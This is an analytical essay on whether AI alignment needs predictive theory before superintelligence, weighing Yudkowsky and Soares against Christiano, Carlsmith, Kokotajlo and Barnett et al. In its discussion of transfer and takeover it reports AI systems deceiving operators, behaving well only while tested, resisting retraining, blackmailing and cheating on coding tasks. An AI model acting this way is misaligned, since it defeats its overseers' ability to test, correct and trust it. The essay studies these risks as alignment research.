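# Theory-first standards for AI alignment, and whether an empirical science of neural networks could meet them

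## What the theory-first standard asks for, and the charge against it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Most of the work is experimental. Researchers train a system, test it, find something wrong and train it again. Some people in the field think that this routine, however well done, cannot justify trusting a system much more capable than any human, because nobody can test it beforehand in the conditions that matter most. Under the theory-first standard they favor, people should trust such a system only once they have a theory that explains how the trained system works and predicts what it will do in those conditions.

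The best-known advocates of the theory-first standard are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, who together wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics answer that the two are really asking for proof, which no empirical science supplies. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how AI systems get their behaviour.

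### How a network gets its values

A neural network is a large mathematical function. In a chatbot the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Between the two sit billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training begins from random weights. The computer feeds in a passage, compares the network's prediction with the word that really came next, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

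θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Developers repeat this step over trillions of words. In later rounds, the network writes answers, people or other AI systems score them, and a similar procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Engineers choose examples and scores, and the training procedure finds weights that do well on them. The engineers never write down what the system should care about. Programmers can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and see what behaviour they encode, as Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

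A network's generalisation is its behaviour on inputs outside its training examples. Roughly speaking, training fixes the function only at those examples, so two networks can agree on all of them and differ elsewhere. Developers therefore test on cases held back from training. Suppose the test cases come from a distribution P and the situations of real use from a distribution Q. The test estimates the average failure rate under P, and if Q is the same as P, the developer can use ordinary statistics to work out how far off the estimate is likely to be. If Q contains situations that never occur under P, the developer cannot put a limit on failures there from the test results alone. A regime is the range of conditions within which people know a theory or measurement to hold. The developer has moved into a new one, and needs either a theory that covers both regimes or an assumption that behaviour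 will not change much between them.

Human evolution is the stock example of how this can go wrong. Natural selection favoured eating whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but people ended up liking ice cream, and only when it is frozen, not melted. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) expected AI training to produce systems that similarly pursue odd correlates of the training signal. Kraus doubts that the parallel is close, because evolution had no engineer who could pause it, look at the results and add awkward test cases.

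The situations that most worry alignment researchers are those in which an AI system could seize power or put itself beyond correction. Soares illustrates the difficulty of testing for this with a country that is considering a man called Bob as its dictator. The citizens first make him mock dictator of a town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job, and he has no army to send against parliament, so his conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with one. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the citizens could fake the army. They argue that an AI that falls for fake weapons is less capable than one that will have real ones, so this would still be a test of the wrong system.

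*Giving AIs safe motivations* is far more hopeful about experiments, but it agrees with much of this. It also starts from the fact that developers cannot safely test directly for how a system treats such options. It then stresses that a serious study of AI behaviour could still achieve a lot, especially with AI systems doing much of the work.

The usual scientific method fits this problem badly. Scientists test a theory against observation and correct it, while engineers build something, watch it break, and build a better one. Both methods need the thing being studied to exist. An AI able to take control from humanity does not exist yet, and once one does, the first failure may leave no chance to try again (the one-try problem). Until then, researchers can experiment on weaker systems or reason about stronger ones, but either way they need a separate argument that those systems resemble the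 real one. Theorists face this problem too because, as *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* points out, their picture of superintelligence also comes from a lifetime of observations, none of which included a superintelligence.

### A science of minds, or an alchemy

In part of his 2023 essay, Soares laments that early AI researchers wanted a theory of cognition and failed to find one, and that engineers later succeeded without one by training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He wrote that without some "science of artificial minds", the prospects for aligning AI smarter than humans looked quite dim.

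He gave fairly specific criteria for having such a science. Researchers would be able to hand-write small programs that do parts of what trained networks do and that nobody previously knew how to write. They would identify strange exploits and edge cases in advance, rather than by trial and error as they do today. Several teams that had demonstrated these abilities would hold competing models of how AI minds change with scale. In his view, regulators could sensibly license a more capable system only in such a world, and only to a developer with "a full detailed understanding of the system" and a solid case that the advance was needed and would not be catastrophic.

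The three obstacles in his title make this harder than it sounds. The understanding that lets people aim an AI also helps them make it more powerful, and Soares guessed that the gains in power would come first. Without a mature theory, regulators cannot tell real solutions from fake ones. Even a good theory must eventually work on its first real trial, under conditions where nobody has tested it. Soares did not much expect anyone to meet his standard, since he concluded that humanity should stop and look for another route altogether, such as uploading human minds to computers, with "make AI a science again" as the fallback.

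One reader of Soares's essay replied that it is odd to say AI became less scientific just when there were working machine minds to study. The Wright brothers did not work out in theory how to steer aircraft before they built capable ones. They followed the published aerodynamics, found that a lot of it was wrong, compiled their own data, and solved the control problem once their glider was good enough. This is a fair point about where theories come from, but it does not help much with Bob, because the Wrights could test their steering in the conditions they meant to fly in.

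Chapter 11 of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", is devoted to this complaint. They restate its central contrast, between a field in its infancy and a mature one, in the supplement's *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* If alchemists in the year 1100 had proposed half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, the number of plans would have been no comfort, because nobody in the field knew enough for any of them to work. In a mature science of AI, researchers would have theories of exactly what changes as a system gets a little smarter, would compare those theories with specific data, and would know which parts of the system to monitor and what the readings meant.

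Their example of monitoring without such knowledge is the *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible that OceanGate used to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. OceanGate fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited them in reply to people who said the hull would fail. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges then showed a permanent change in strain. The company made a few more deep dives without trouble. In June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, the company would have known which reading meant danger.

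The OceanGate example fits their argument less neatly than they need. The company's own director of marine operations warned in January 2018 that repeated pressure could damage the hull and that monitoring would not be enough, and the company fired him. Someone there knew enough, and the company's unwillingness to listen was at least as much to blame as its inadequate theory. A better theory would not obviously have made the company listen.

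In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) turn the demand for evidence back on Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book, they complain, contains little evidence for its thesis and relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. An advocate of the theory-first standard can reply that the two sides do not carry equal burdens, since a rough argument is enough to make someone hesitate before an irreversible step but not to justify taking it. This reply supports caution, but it gives less support to Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim that with present methods everyone will predictably die.

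### Where the charge of demanding proof comes from

The charge has a basis in what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. In October he wrote about "provably correct Friendly AI" ("Friendly AI" is an older name for an aligned system). In December he described a mind that modifies itself in steps that are provably correct, or at least provably noncatastrophic, and said he could see no other way to aim a mind narrowly enough. MIRI later added these passages to a note in its *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013).

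In a 2005 message included in the same note, Yudkowsky explained what he wanted proof for. An AI that rewrites itself many times has many chances to go wrong. If each of 10,000 rewrites carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of corrupting the system's goals, the chance of avoiding corruption throughout would be 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But if the axioms are consistent, Yudkowsky wrote, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. The proofs he had in mind seem to have concerned the internal structure of a self-modifying program, and MIRI read him that way too. They were not proofs that the program would do good in the world.

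MIRI's essay mostly warns against trusting the word "provable". In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme would be as hard as factoring large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the security was conditional from the start. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, which the proof did not cover. Another "provably secure" scheme, published in 2007, was broken two years later because its four-page proof contained an error. A proof about any AI could fail in the same two ways, through a wrong specification or a mistake in the proof. Yet the essay also gives MIRI's message as "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." In 2013, then, MIRI held that proof was necessary but could not guarantee safety, though it did not expect to need a proof covering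 an entire system. Critics who thought MIRI demanded proofs had some basis for saying so.

By 2019 alignment researchers were debating two claims about the need for proof on their forums, and the two are easy to confuse. The normative claim is that, given the stakes, it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without something close to proof that the result will be good. The empirical claim is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without something like a proof. Someone who thinks ordinary testing would probably turn out fine can reject the empirical claim and leave the normative one open. Turning "running this system will be beneficial" into a formal statement is itself an informal, error-prone job, so defenders of proof tended to fall back on narrower targets, such as bounds on certain kinds of learning error.

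Yudkowsky and Soares now reject the demand for provably safe AI. In the supplement, they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* and add that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. Their example is a computer whose circuit diagram provably prevents a program from changing a certain memory cell. In the "rowhammer" attack, a program rapidly rewrites the cells on either side, and the electromagnetic disturbance flips the protected one. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes ideal transistors. In 2026 Yudkowsky dropped the "probably", writing that mathematics cannot, even in principle, prove an AI safe and that MIRI had known this from the start. He also denied ever having said that alignment must come out right from pure theory. The 2013 essay supports him about guarantees, but not if he also means to deny that MIRI ever called proof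 a necessary condition, which it once did.

Other people do ask for proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023) is a manifesto for designs that rest on proof, and critics of the theory-first standard easily confuse its programme with MIRI's.

### Four strengths of the bar

Much of the quarrel comes from people using "guarantee", "theory" and "proof" for demands of very different severity. At least four are in play.

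| Bar | What a developer would have to show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive proof | A formal statement of safety follows by logic from a formal description of the system and its surroundings | The description or the statement does not match reality, or the proof contains a mistake |
| Bound on the probability of failure | The chance of catastrophe lies below a stated figure, say one in a million | The figure comes from cases unlike those ahead, or the rare failure happens |
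| Cross-regime theory | A theory tested in one regime gives a definite forecast for another | The theory breaks down somewhere between the two |
| Measured trends plus a safety margin | Measurements follow a steady pattern, and the system stays well short of the point where the pattern reaches danger | The pattern changes inside the margin |

A proof that a system is safe is a much stronger claim than a bound on its risk. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of a machine that synthesises DNA. Estimating that it will produce a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is very different from guaranteeing that it never will, and advocates of formal guarantees mostly promise the guarantee. A bound also differs from a theory. An insurer can estimate how often houses burn without knowing any chemistry, and a physicist can explain a flame without being able to make that estimate.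 Extrapolating a trend requires the least, because it can be done without explaining the trend, given some confidence that it will hold until the next measurement.

In their stated position, Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a cross-regime theory. The supplement calls for "strong predictive theories" and an "unfair" level of predictability, and they also say there that they approve of society taking justified risks. But one of their parables implies a stricter standard. In it, aliens offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if it fails. Scientists discover Newtonian mechanics, which predicts nearly everything they can measure, and ask permission to launch. A regulator refuses because Newton's theory cannot account for a small drift in Mercury's orbit. The regulator is right, because the theory fails near the speed of light.

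That regulator has rejected a theory whose predictive record is about as good as any in history. If one unexplained anomaly is enough to reject a theory, the standard has moved from reasonable expectation towards guaranteed extrapolation, an assurance that what held in tested conditions will hold in untested ones. Probably no science could meet that standard. Even general relativity, which explained Mercury's orbit, has still not been reconciled with quantum theory. In this case the critics have a point, even if nobody has mentioned proof.

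The parable looks more reasonable once distance is taken into account. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second, where Newton's formula for momentum is off by roughly three parts in ten billion. At half the speed of light, the true momentum exceeds Newton's figure by about 15%. The same theory, with the same unresolved anomaly, is therefore accurate enough for the satellite but useless for the delivery. Soares drew this lesson himself in 2023, when he advised giving the first powerful AI systems the smallest task that would do the job, to rely on the theory as little as possible.

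If strictness should depend on distance, it matters a good deal how far the first dangerous system will be from the last one that people could safely study. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between the two, and that without one, developers could carry alignment forward a step at a time. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* accepts that the gap is dangerous but argues that developers can partly choose its width by taking smaller steps and testing superhuman models in bounded, survivable ways, though most of this would require competition between them to ease significantly.

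## Does a single irreversible attempt justify a stricter standard?

Taking smaller steps helps only while people can survive a misstep. Yudkowsky thinks that at some point they won't be able to, and *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) sets out the consequences. He had said for years that humanity gets one try at artificial superintelligence (ASI), but he felt that many people in AI safety kept hearing a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about it from experiments. In the post, he tries to separate the two claims with examples from engineering and war.

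### Two space probes and a line of forts

NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years. Nobody could go and repair it, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another message. The engineers could fix the lander remotely only while it could still receive updates. A plan to retrain an AI that misbehaves has the same weakness if the misbehaviour includes resisting the retraining.

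NASA launched the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines, and exploded when the craft brought its engine back into use. NASA had flown earlier probes, owned vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics about as exactly as it needed to. But no test on Earth reproduced the conditions of use, which included eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity, and that difference probably led to the failure.

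Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to show that a project can allow only one try even though most of its parts allow many. France began building this chain of forts along its eastern borders in 1929, and it would have worked well in the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster, with air cover, and France fell. It had survived losing individual soldiers and positions, but it couldn't go back to 1929 and extend the forts. Similarly, a company can redesign a running shoe twenty times, but its founders usually get only one chance to build the company.

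In all these cases, he argues, people would have failed sooner without experience and testing, which taught them a great deal but not enough. He thinks AI developers are in a much worse position, because they understand what goes on inside their systems far less well than NASA understood conditions in space. He also thinks that good engineers succeed at unforgiving projects largely by turning most of them down. An aerospace engineer asked for a contagious virus that reverses ageing, for example, would refuse, because science has no good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. On this view, the theory-first standard applies before a project starts, because NASA's careful procedures are useful only once there is a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons.

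The examples don't clearly support that standard, though. The Mars Observer failed even though NASA had the mature theory that alchemists lack. The Viking update was an ordinary mistake that more checking on the ground might have caught. French war games had suggested that an army could come through the Ardennes, and the high command ignored them. It isn't obvious that more theory would have saved any of the three. The three examples Yudkowsky chose are also all failures. One reader pointed out that Germany, too, had only one try at invading France in 1940, and it won. A war is a one-try problem for both sides, so having only one try doesn't by itself mean that failure is likely.

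### Learning something and learning enough

The replies that annoyed Yudkowsky go back to 2022, when he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives reasons to expect disaster. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, answered it the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He said Yudkowsky often treated the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try as if it meant that they can't learn anything about alignment before then. Christiano accepted the first claim but not the second. He pointed out that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, and standards for understanding the inside of a network that they could not yet meet, so they could do fairly traditional research and development on these and get feedback about what worked.

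Christiano conceded, however, that humanity usually settles hard technical arguments by watching things fail. He also thought that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so people may not be forced to solve it until it is too late. They will therefore have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the largest questions. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

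Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, commented that he had privately written a similar list. He thought talk of a first critical try understated the value of trial and error on non-critical tries. For example, AI systems might try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study and correct the deception.

Commenters on the 2026 post argued at length about whether these replies misread Yudkowsky. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, collected quotations from Christiano, Marks and others and said that they attacked a position Yudkowsky doesn't hold. The alleged mistake is like one Bob might make if Alice asked whether they would sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent. If Bob answered that she was playing down the importance of sales, he would miss her question about the amount. Ryan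 Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found the quoted replies perfectly reasonable. He thought the disagreement was about how much of what people learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones, and that nothing in the post could settle that.

Another reader checked the 2022 list, where Yudkowsky had written that people can "gather all sorts of information beforehand" from less powerful systems. He therefore never claimed that experiments teach nothing. But the rest of the list is so pessimistic about the value of that information that this reader rated Christiano's paraphrase a mild exaggeration and Marks's an accurate summary. That seems about right. Habryka is still correct that something can be important without being sufficient. NASA depends on trial and error more than most organisations do because it can't fix a probe after launch.

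Marks then restated his view that each level of capability carries some probability of a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover, and that this probability depends heavily on what people do beforehand with weaker systems. They can do alignment research on those systems, put them to work on safety, and use the time to make the rest of the world harder to attack. He complained that Yudkowsky lists ways in which such preparation can fail and seldom engages with the best reasons for expecting it to work. Both sides therefore accept that there will be critical tries and that experiments teach something about them, but they disagree about whether experiments will teach enough.

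A workshop exercise in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* shows what "enough" can depend on. Participants must say where on the floor to put a cup so that a metal ball, rolling down a toy ramp and off the edge, will land in it. They may measure whatever they like. They may roll the ball down the ramp and stop it at the bottom, or throw it through the air. But they get only one complete run. If the ramp ends level, at height h above the rim of the cup, a ball leaving it at speed v lands at a horizontal distance of

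d = v√(2h/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres a second and a height of 80 centimetres, that comes to about 81 centimetres. The partial runs supply v, and a well-tested law connects them to the run that nobody is allowed to rehearse. Without some such connection, the participants could measure v a thousand times and still not know where to put the cup. With AI, people disagree about whether they have a connection of this kind and, if they don't, how to get one.

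### Whether there has to be a critical try

How worrying a critical try is depends on how likely it is to fail. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that any action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if the action would be disastrous were the assumption false. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try on the assumption that it contains no deadly poison, and would not survive to learn from being wrong. A scientist who does a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano is making one on behalf of the human species. If people never want some outcome to happen, they have to avoid it every time, including the first. This is not a worry when the outcome is extremely unlikely, but it is when there is reason to think failure fairly likely, and Carlsmith allows that AI alignment might be such a case.

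He also points out that people do get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing and Fermi's first nuclear reactor, usually by working in lower-stakes conditions similar enough to the real ones. He thinks the core worry about AI is that developers can't do the same. But that is an extra claim that doesn't follow from failure being permanent.

It also isn't certain that every kind of critical try has to happen. Carlsmith ties the idea to the point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. The systems in that position might be a single AI agent, a group of agents able to coordinate, or a group whose members each grab power at about the same time without coordinating, perhaps because a war has left everyone vulnerable. He thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from reaching that point by keeping the rest of the world strong enough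 to resist it. But resisting one superintelligent hacker may take other superintelligent systems, and those systems would together have the power that none of them has alone. People could try to stop the systems from coordinating, but this would get harder as the systems became more capable, and it wouldn't help if they all took the same opportunity separately. Humans have a better chance if the attempts are months apart, since they can deal with one before the next begins.

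Barnett and colleagues, like Kraus, doubt that there is a sharp line between "before" and "after". They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, where people can observe and correct problems, as they could if they were genetically engineering smarter humans over many generations. Yudkowsky answers with the Maginot Line again. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France still had no time to rebuild its forts between battalions. Gradual change helps only if people can notice a problem, find a remedy and test it before the next stage arrives. Barnett and colleagues show that there may be intermediate stages, but not that they will last long enough for this.

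### How low the risk has to be

Suppose that a developer can either run a new system or leave it alone for good. Running it brings a benefit B if it works and a loss L if it fails, and it fails with probability p. Leaving it alone is worth zero. Going ahead is better if

(1 − p)B − pL > 0, which is the same as p < B/(B + L)

If L is ten times B, p has to be below about 9%, and if L is a thousand times B, below about 0.1%. Irreversibility makes L larger. When people can recover and try again, they still get the benefit later, so L is little more than the damage. When they can't, L also includes everything they would have gone on to do.

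If there is more than one try, the threshold also applies to the whole series. In his reply to Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects several tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If two independent tries each have a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. To keep that chance below 0.1% over ten tries, each try's chance of failure would have to be below about 0.01%.

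In practice nobody has to choose between now and never. Suppose that waiting lowers the failure probability from p₀ to p₁ and that the delay costs c. Waiting is better if

(p₀ − p₁)(B + L) > c

When L is much larger than B, the left side is close to L times the fall in p. Suppose L = 1,000B and the probability of failure is 0.05%, low enough that going ahead is better than never going ahead. If a year of research would lower that probability to 0.04%, waiting gains about 0.1B. If the delay reduces the benefit by only 2%, the developer should wait, even though it passed the original test. So the option of waiting makes the standard stricter, as long as people learn something while they wait.

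But delay can also be dangerous. If there is a 1% chance that a careless rival goes first during the same year, and the rival's failure probability is ten percentage points higher, the expected loss on the same figures is about 1B, ten times what the research gained. A developer in a race may therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a government that can make everyone wait, even if both use the same risk estimates.

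This may explain why Yudkowsky once set a surprisingly low bar. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AI powerful enough to carry out a task that ended the danger, provided it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That is 500 times looser than the 0.1% in the example above, but he was assuming that unless someone carried out such a task, somebody else would destroy the world within a few years. If holding back leaves a probability q of the same catastrophe, then going ahead makes sense roughly when the probability p that it causes the catastrophe is below q. The worldwide halt that he and Soares now advocate would lower q, which would make a large risk much harder to justify.

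In 2022, then, Yudkowsky rejected AI developers' plans because he thought their methods would almost certainly fail, not because they missed an extremely strict target. Kokotajlo is less pessimistic about this part of the problem. If the only difficulties were a single critical try and the usual over-optimism, he would put the chance of success at about two in three. He gives the companies' present plans an 80 or 90% chance of failure, much of it due to the need for several tries, the race between companies, secrecy, and poor understanding of how AI works. But even a one-in-three chance of failure is more than 300 times the 0.1% threshold, so his milder estimate would still rule out going ahead if people could safely wait.

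The stakes determine how low p must be, but a developer can use any kind of evidence that shows p is that low. For example, people trust bottled water because they and others have drunk a lot of it, although almost none of them have a theory of why it is safe.

High stakes do make it harder to trust an inference from one set of conditions to another. Say that a developer has tested weaker systems so thoroughly that failure is out of the question if the results carry over to the dangerous system. Let t be the probability that they do carry over, and r the probability of failure if they don't. Then

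p = (1 − t)r

If r is 50%, the developer needs t to be above 99.8% to get p below 0.1%. That is a lot of confidence to have in tests on a different system. A theorist faces the same equation, with t as the probability that the theory still holds in the new regime, and so needs the same confidence in a theory of minds that nobody has seen. The one-try problem is therefore a reason to distrust weak evidence from either experiments or theory. To justify the theory-first standard, its advocates also need the premise that experiments on weaker systems transfer poorly to stronger ones and that a theory would do better.

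### Do results from weaker systems carry over?

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test an AI on inputs where it can't do great harm, and make sure it will still behave when it has an option to take control, which they can't safely test. Carlsmith doesn't think this problem has to be very hard in itself. He is quite sure, for example, that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. And an AI only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one that anyone can imagine. But he lists five things that make the problem harder for advanced AI.

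People may misjudge the AI's behaviour even in safe tests. If they can't tell when it is lying, they may reward it for lying. Even when they recognise bad behaviour, they may be unable to train it out. As of 2025, developers could not make their models resist every jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training), even though the models were capable of refusing and the developers could recognise the failures. Data is also scarce. Nobody can observe how an AI would act in a world where someone had cured cancer, and tasks that take months are too slow to use in large numbers. The shortage gets worse as systems improve, because a system that is very good at manipulation or hacking is dangerous in more situations, which leaves fewer safe ones to test it in.

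The remaining two difficulties, that the AI may be working against the tests and that people can't see how it thinks, together make the best case for doubting that test results carry over. Kokotajlo points out that rockets and cars don't try to work out whether someone is testing them. He asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is always 1 in tests and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other computations, and the engineers can't read the code. They could run any number of successful tests and learn very little about the flight. Kokotajlo adds that an AI might change even if it never meant to deceive anyone. A huge number of copies, working together and making new discoveries every hour, will come across ideas that never arose in testing, some of which might change what the copies want.

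Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that some problems do not appear at safe levels of capability. He expected deliberate deception of the operators to appear late. His explicit guess was that it comes about midway in the order in which problems appear, which would leave about half of them to appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, create each in a weaker system, and find remedies that still worked in the stronger one. Because the midway position is only a guess, the argument gives no reliable estimate of how many problems would stay hidden.

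Christiano denied that the foreseeable way of building AI requires a drastic jump in capability. He argued that developers keep training a system as its capability gradually rises, so alignment at each stage needs to carry over only to the next stage, not survive a sudden leap from stupid to brilliant. He thought researchers could study deception in advance. If they failed to solve it, they would lose, but if they solved it, they could see the problems behind it. He also expected AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it became able to overpower people.

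Carlsmith is hopeful for a different reason. Researchers can quickly and fairly cheaply test an AI in an enormous number of safe situations. When they find something worrying, such as blackmail, they can vary the circumstances one at a time until they know what triggers it, then change the training and test again, which psychologists cannot do with people. He thinks the results might support detailed theories of how AI systems behave, so the experiments could produce the theory that advocates of the theory-first standard say is missing. But researchers must first stop the AI from faking good behaviour, and he says the available methods for this could easily fail. If they succeed, the AI may still behave unexpectedly when it moves from safe situations to dangerous ones, but it will not be trying to hide how it would behave.

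Barnett and colleagues write that OpenAI's language models became dramatically easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and patched them, without discovering any general solution to alignment. This record covers several large increases in capability, and it supports transfer from one tested system to the next. It is much weaker evidence about the step that worries Yudkowsky, from those systems to one that could take over the world. People survived every failure that led to a patch, and none of these models has been in a position to take over and refrained.

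Nobody can measure transfer to a system able to take over until someone builds one, so the evidence before then has to come from smaller steps. Kokotajlo treats being a "first try" as a matter of degree. Launching new astronauts in a space capsule identical to ten that have flown successfully, for example, is hardly a first try. Developers can make a critical try less of a first by running realistic tests of very similar situations, if they can keep the AI from recognising them as tests. They can make it less critical with monitoring and layers of backup, so that a failure does not become a catastrophe. Kokotajlo puts much of his remaining hope in tools for reading what goes on inside a network, which might catch a failure in time.

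On this evidence, the premise that experiments transfer poorly is plausible for systems that can tell when people are testing them and have a reason to behave differently. It is much weaker for systems that lack either that ability or that reason. This is a reason to demand more than good behaviour in tests, but the extra requirement could be a reliable way of detecting deception rather than a complete theory of minds. The premise that a theory would transfer better has less support, because nobody has a theory to test.

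### The untested theory on the other side

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism is itself an untested theory. They ask for falsifiable predictions about earlier systems, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, which would be unreasonable. In November 2025 they wrote that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a company trains its chatbot to seem friendly, so friendliness reveals little about its motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to saying that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The cookies are compatible with a plot, but they argue that nobody should believe in one without specific evidence.

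Yudkowsky and Soares do cite specific cases in which AI systems blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or encouraged users' delusions, and they take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and that a "human drives" theory fits it better. This is a fair objection to the word "alien". But a superintelligent human could be dangerous too, as one reader of the Barnett essay noted. The cases are also examples of developers not getting the behaviour they wanted, which is the part of the pessimists' theory that matters most here.

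Their complaint about predictions is harder to answer. If optimists and pessimists both expect an AI to behave well while people are watching, its good behaviour can't show which side is right. Pessimists can reasonably refuse to be reassured by it, but they can't count it as evidence for their view either. Christiano made a related complaint in 2022, writing that if Yudkowsky had been making concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost a lot of them to people who thought more like Christiano.

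The best reply is still that the two sides carry unequal burdens, and the threshold can be used to quantify the difference. Suppose someone gives the pessimistic theory only a 10% chance of being right, and thinks catastrophe is 50% likely if it is. Then their p is at least 5%, fifty times the threshold in the example where L is a thousand times B. Developers who want to go ahead have to lower that number, and they can't do so just by pointing out that nobody has tested the theory.

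Anyone could use this reply to veto anything by inventing a catastrophe. Someone might claim that the small experiment near the supervolcano has a 10% chance of setting it off. The sensible response is to ask where the 10% comes from. For AI, part of the answer is that people can already describe the strategy they fear. An AI that wanted something its developers didn't could behave well throughout training and act differently once it was safe to do so. If a person can think of this, a sufficiently capable AI can too. That makes the danger possible, and the AI systems that have already blackmailed and cheated make it somewhat less remote. An estimate of 10% doesn't seem absurd, but neither argument justifies anything close to certainty.

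Yudkowsky and Soares claim to be nearly certain about what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. To know that, they would need a theory that had made successful predictions about the systems people can study and that gave a definite forecast for the ones they can't. They ask for such a theory from anyone who wants to build superintelligence, but they don't have one either.

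## Two Manhattan Project calculations: the first reactor and the ignition of the atmosphere

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of people who had the right kind of theory and used it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, also in their book's online supplement, describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first nuclear reactor on 2 December 1942, as part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The reactor was a "pile" of graphite bricks and lumps of uranium in a rackets court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. It had no containment building, and high-school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the experiment went safely because Fermi knew the rules that governed the pile before he ran it. He did know them, but he also relied on a great deal of measurement.

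### Why a pile changes at 1

A uranium nucleus that splits releases a few neutrons, about 2.2 on average by Fermi's estimate. Some escape from the pile, and others disappear into the graphite, into impurities, or into uranium that doesn't split. The rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A few uranium nuclei are always splitting by themselves, which gives the pile a small steady supply of neutrons, S per generation. If k is below 1, the neutron population settles at

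S(1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S/(1 − k)

When k is 0.9, the population is ten times the supply, and when k is 0.999, it is a thousand times as large as the supply. When k is 1, the sum grows without limit. When k is above 1, each generation is larger than the last, and the population grows exponentially until something brings k down.

Fermi's group built thirty experimental piles before this one, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), and all of them were too small to keep a reaction going. Someone going by that record alone would have expected the thirty-first to level off too. Fermi knew it wouldn't because he had a theory. The example best supports the theory-first side here, because the trend from the earlier piles gave the wrong prediction.

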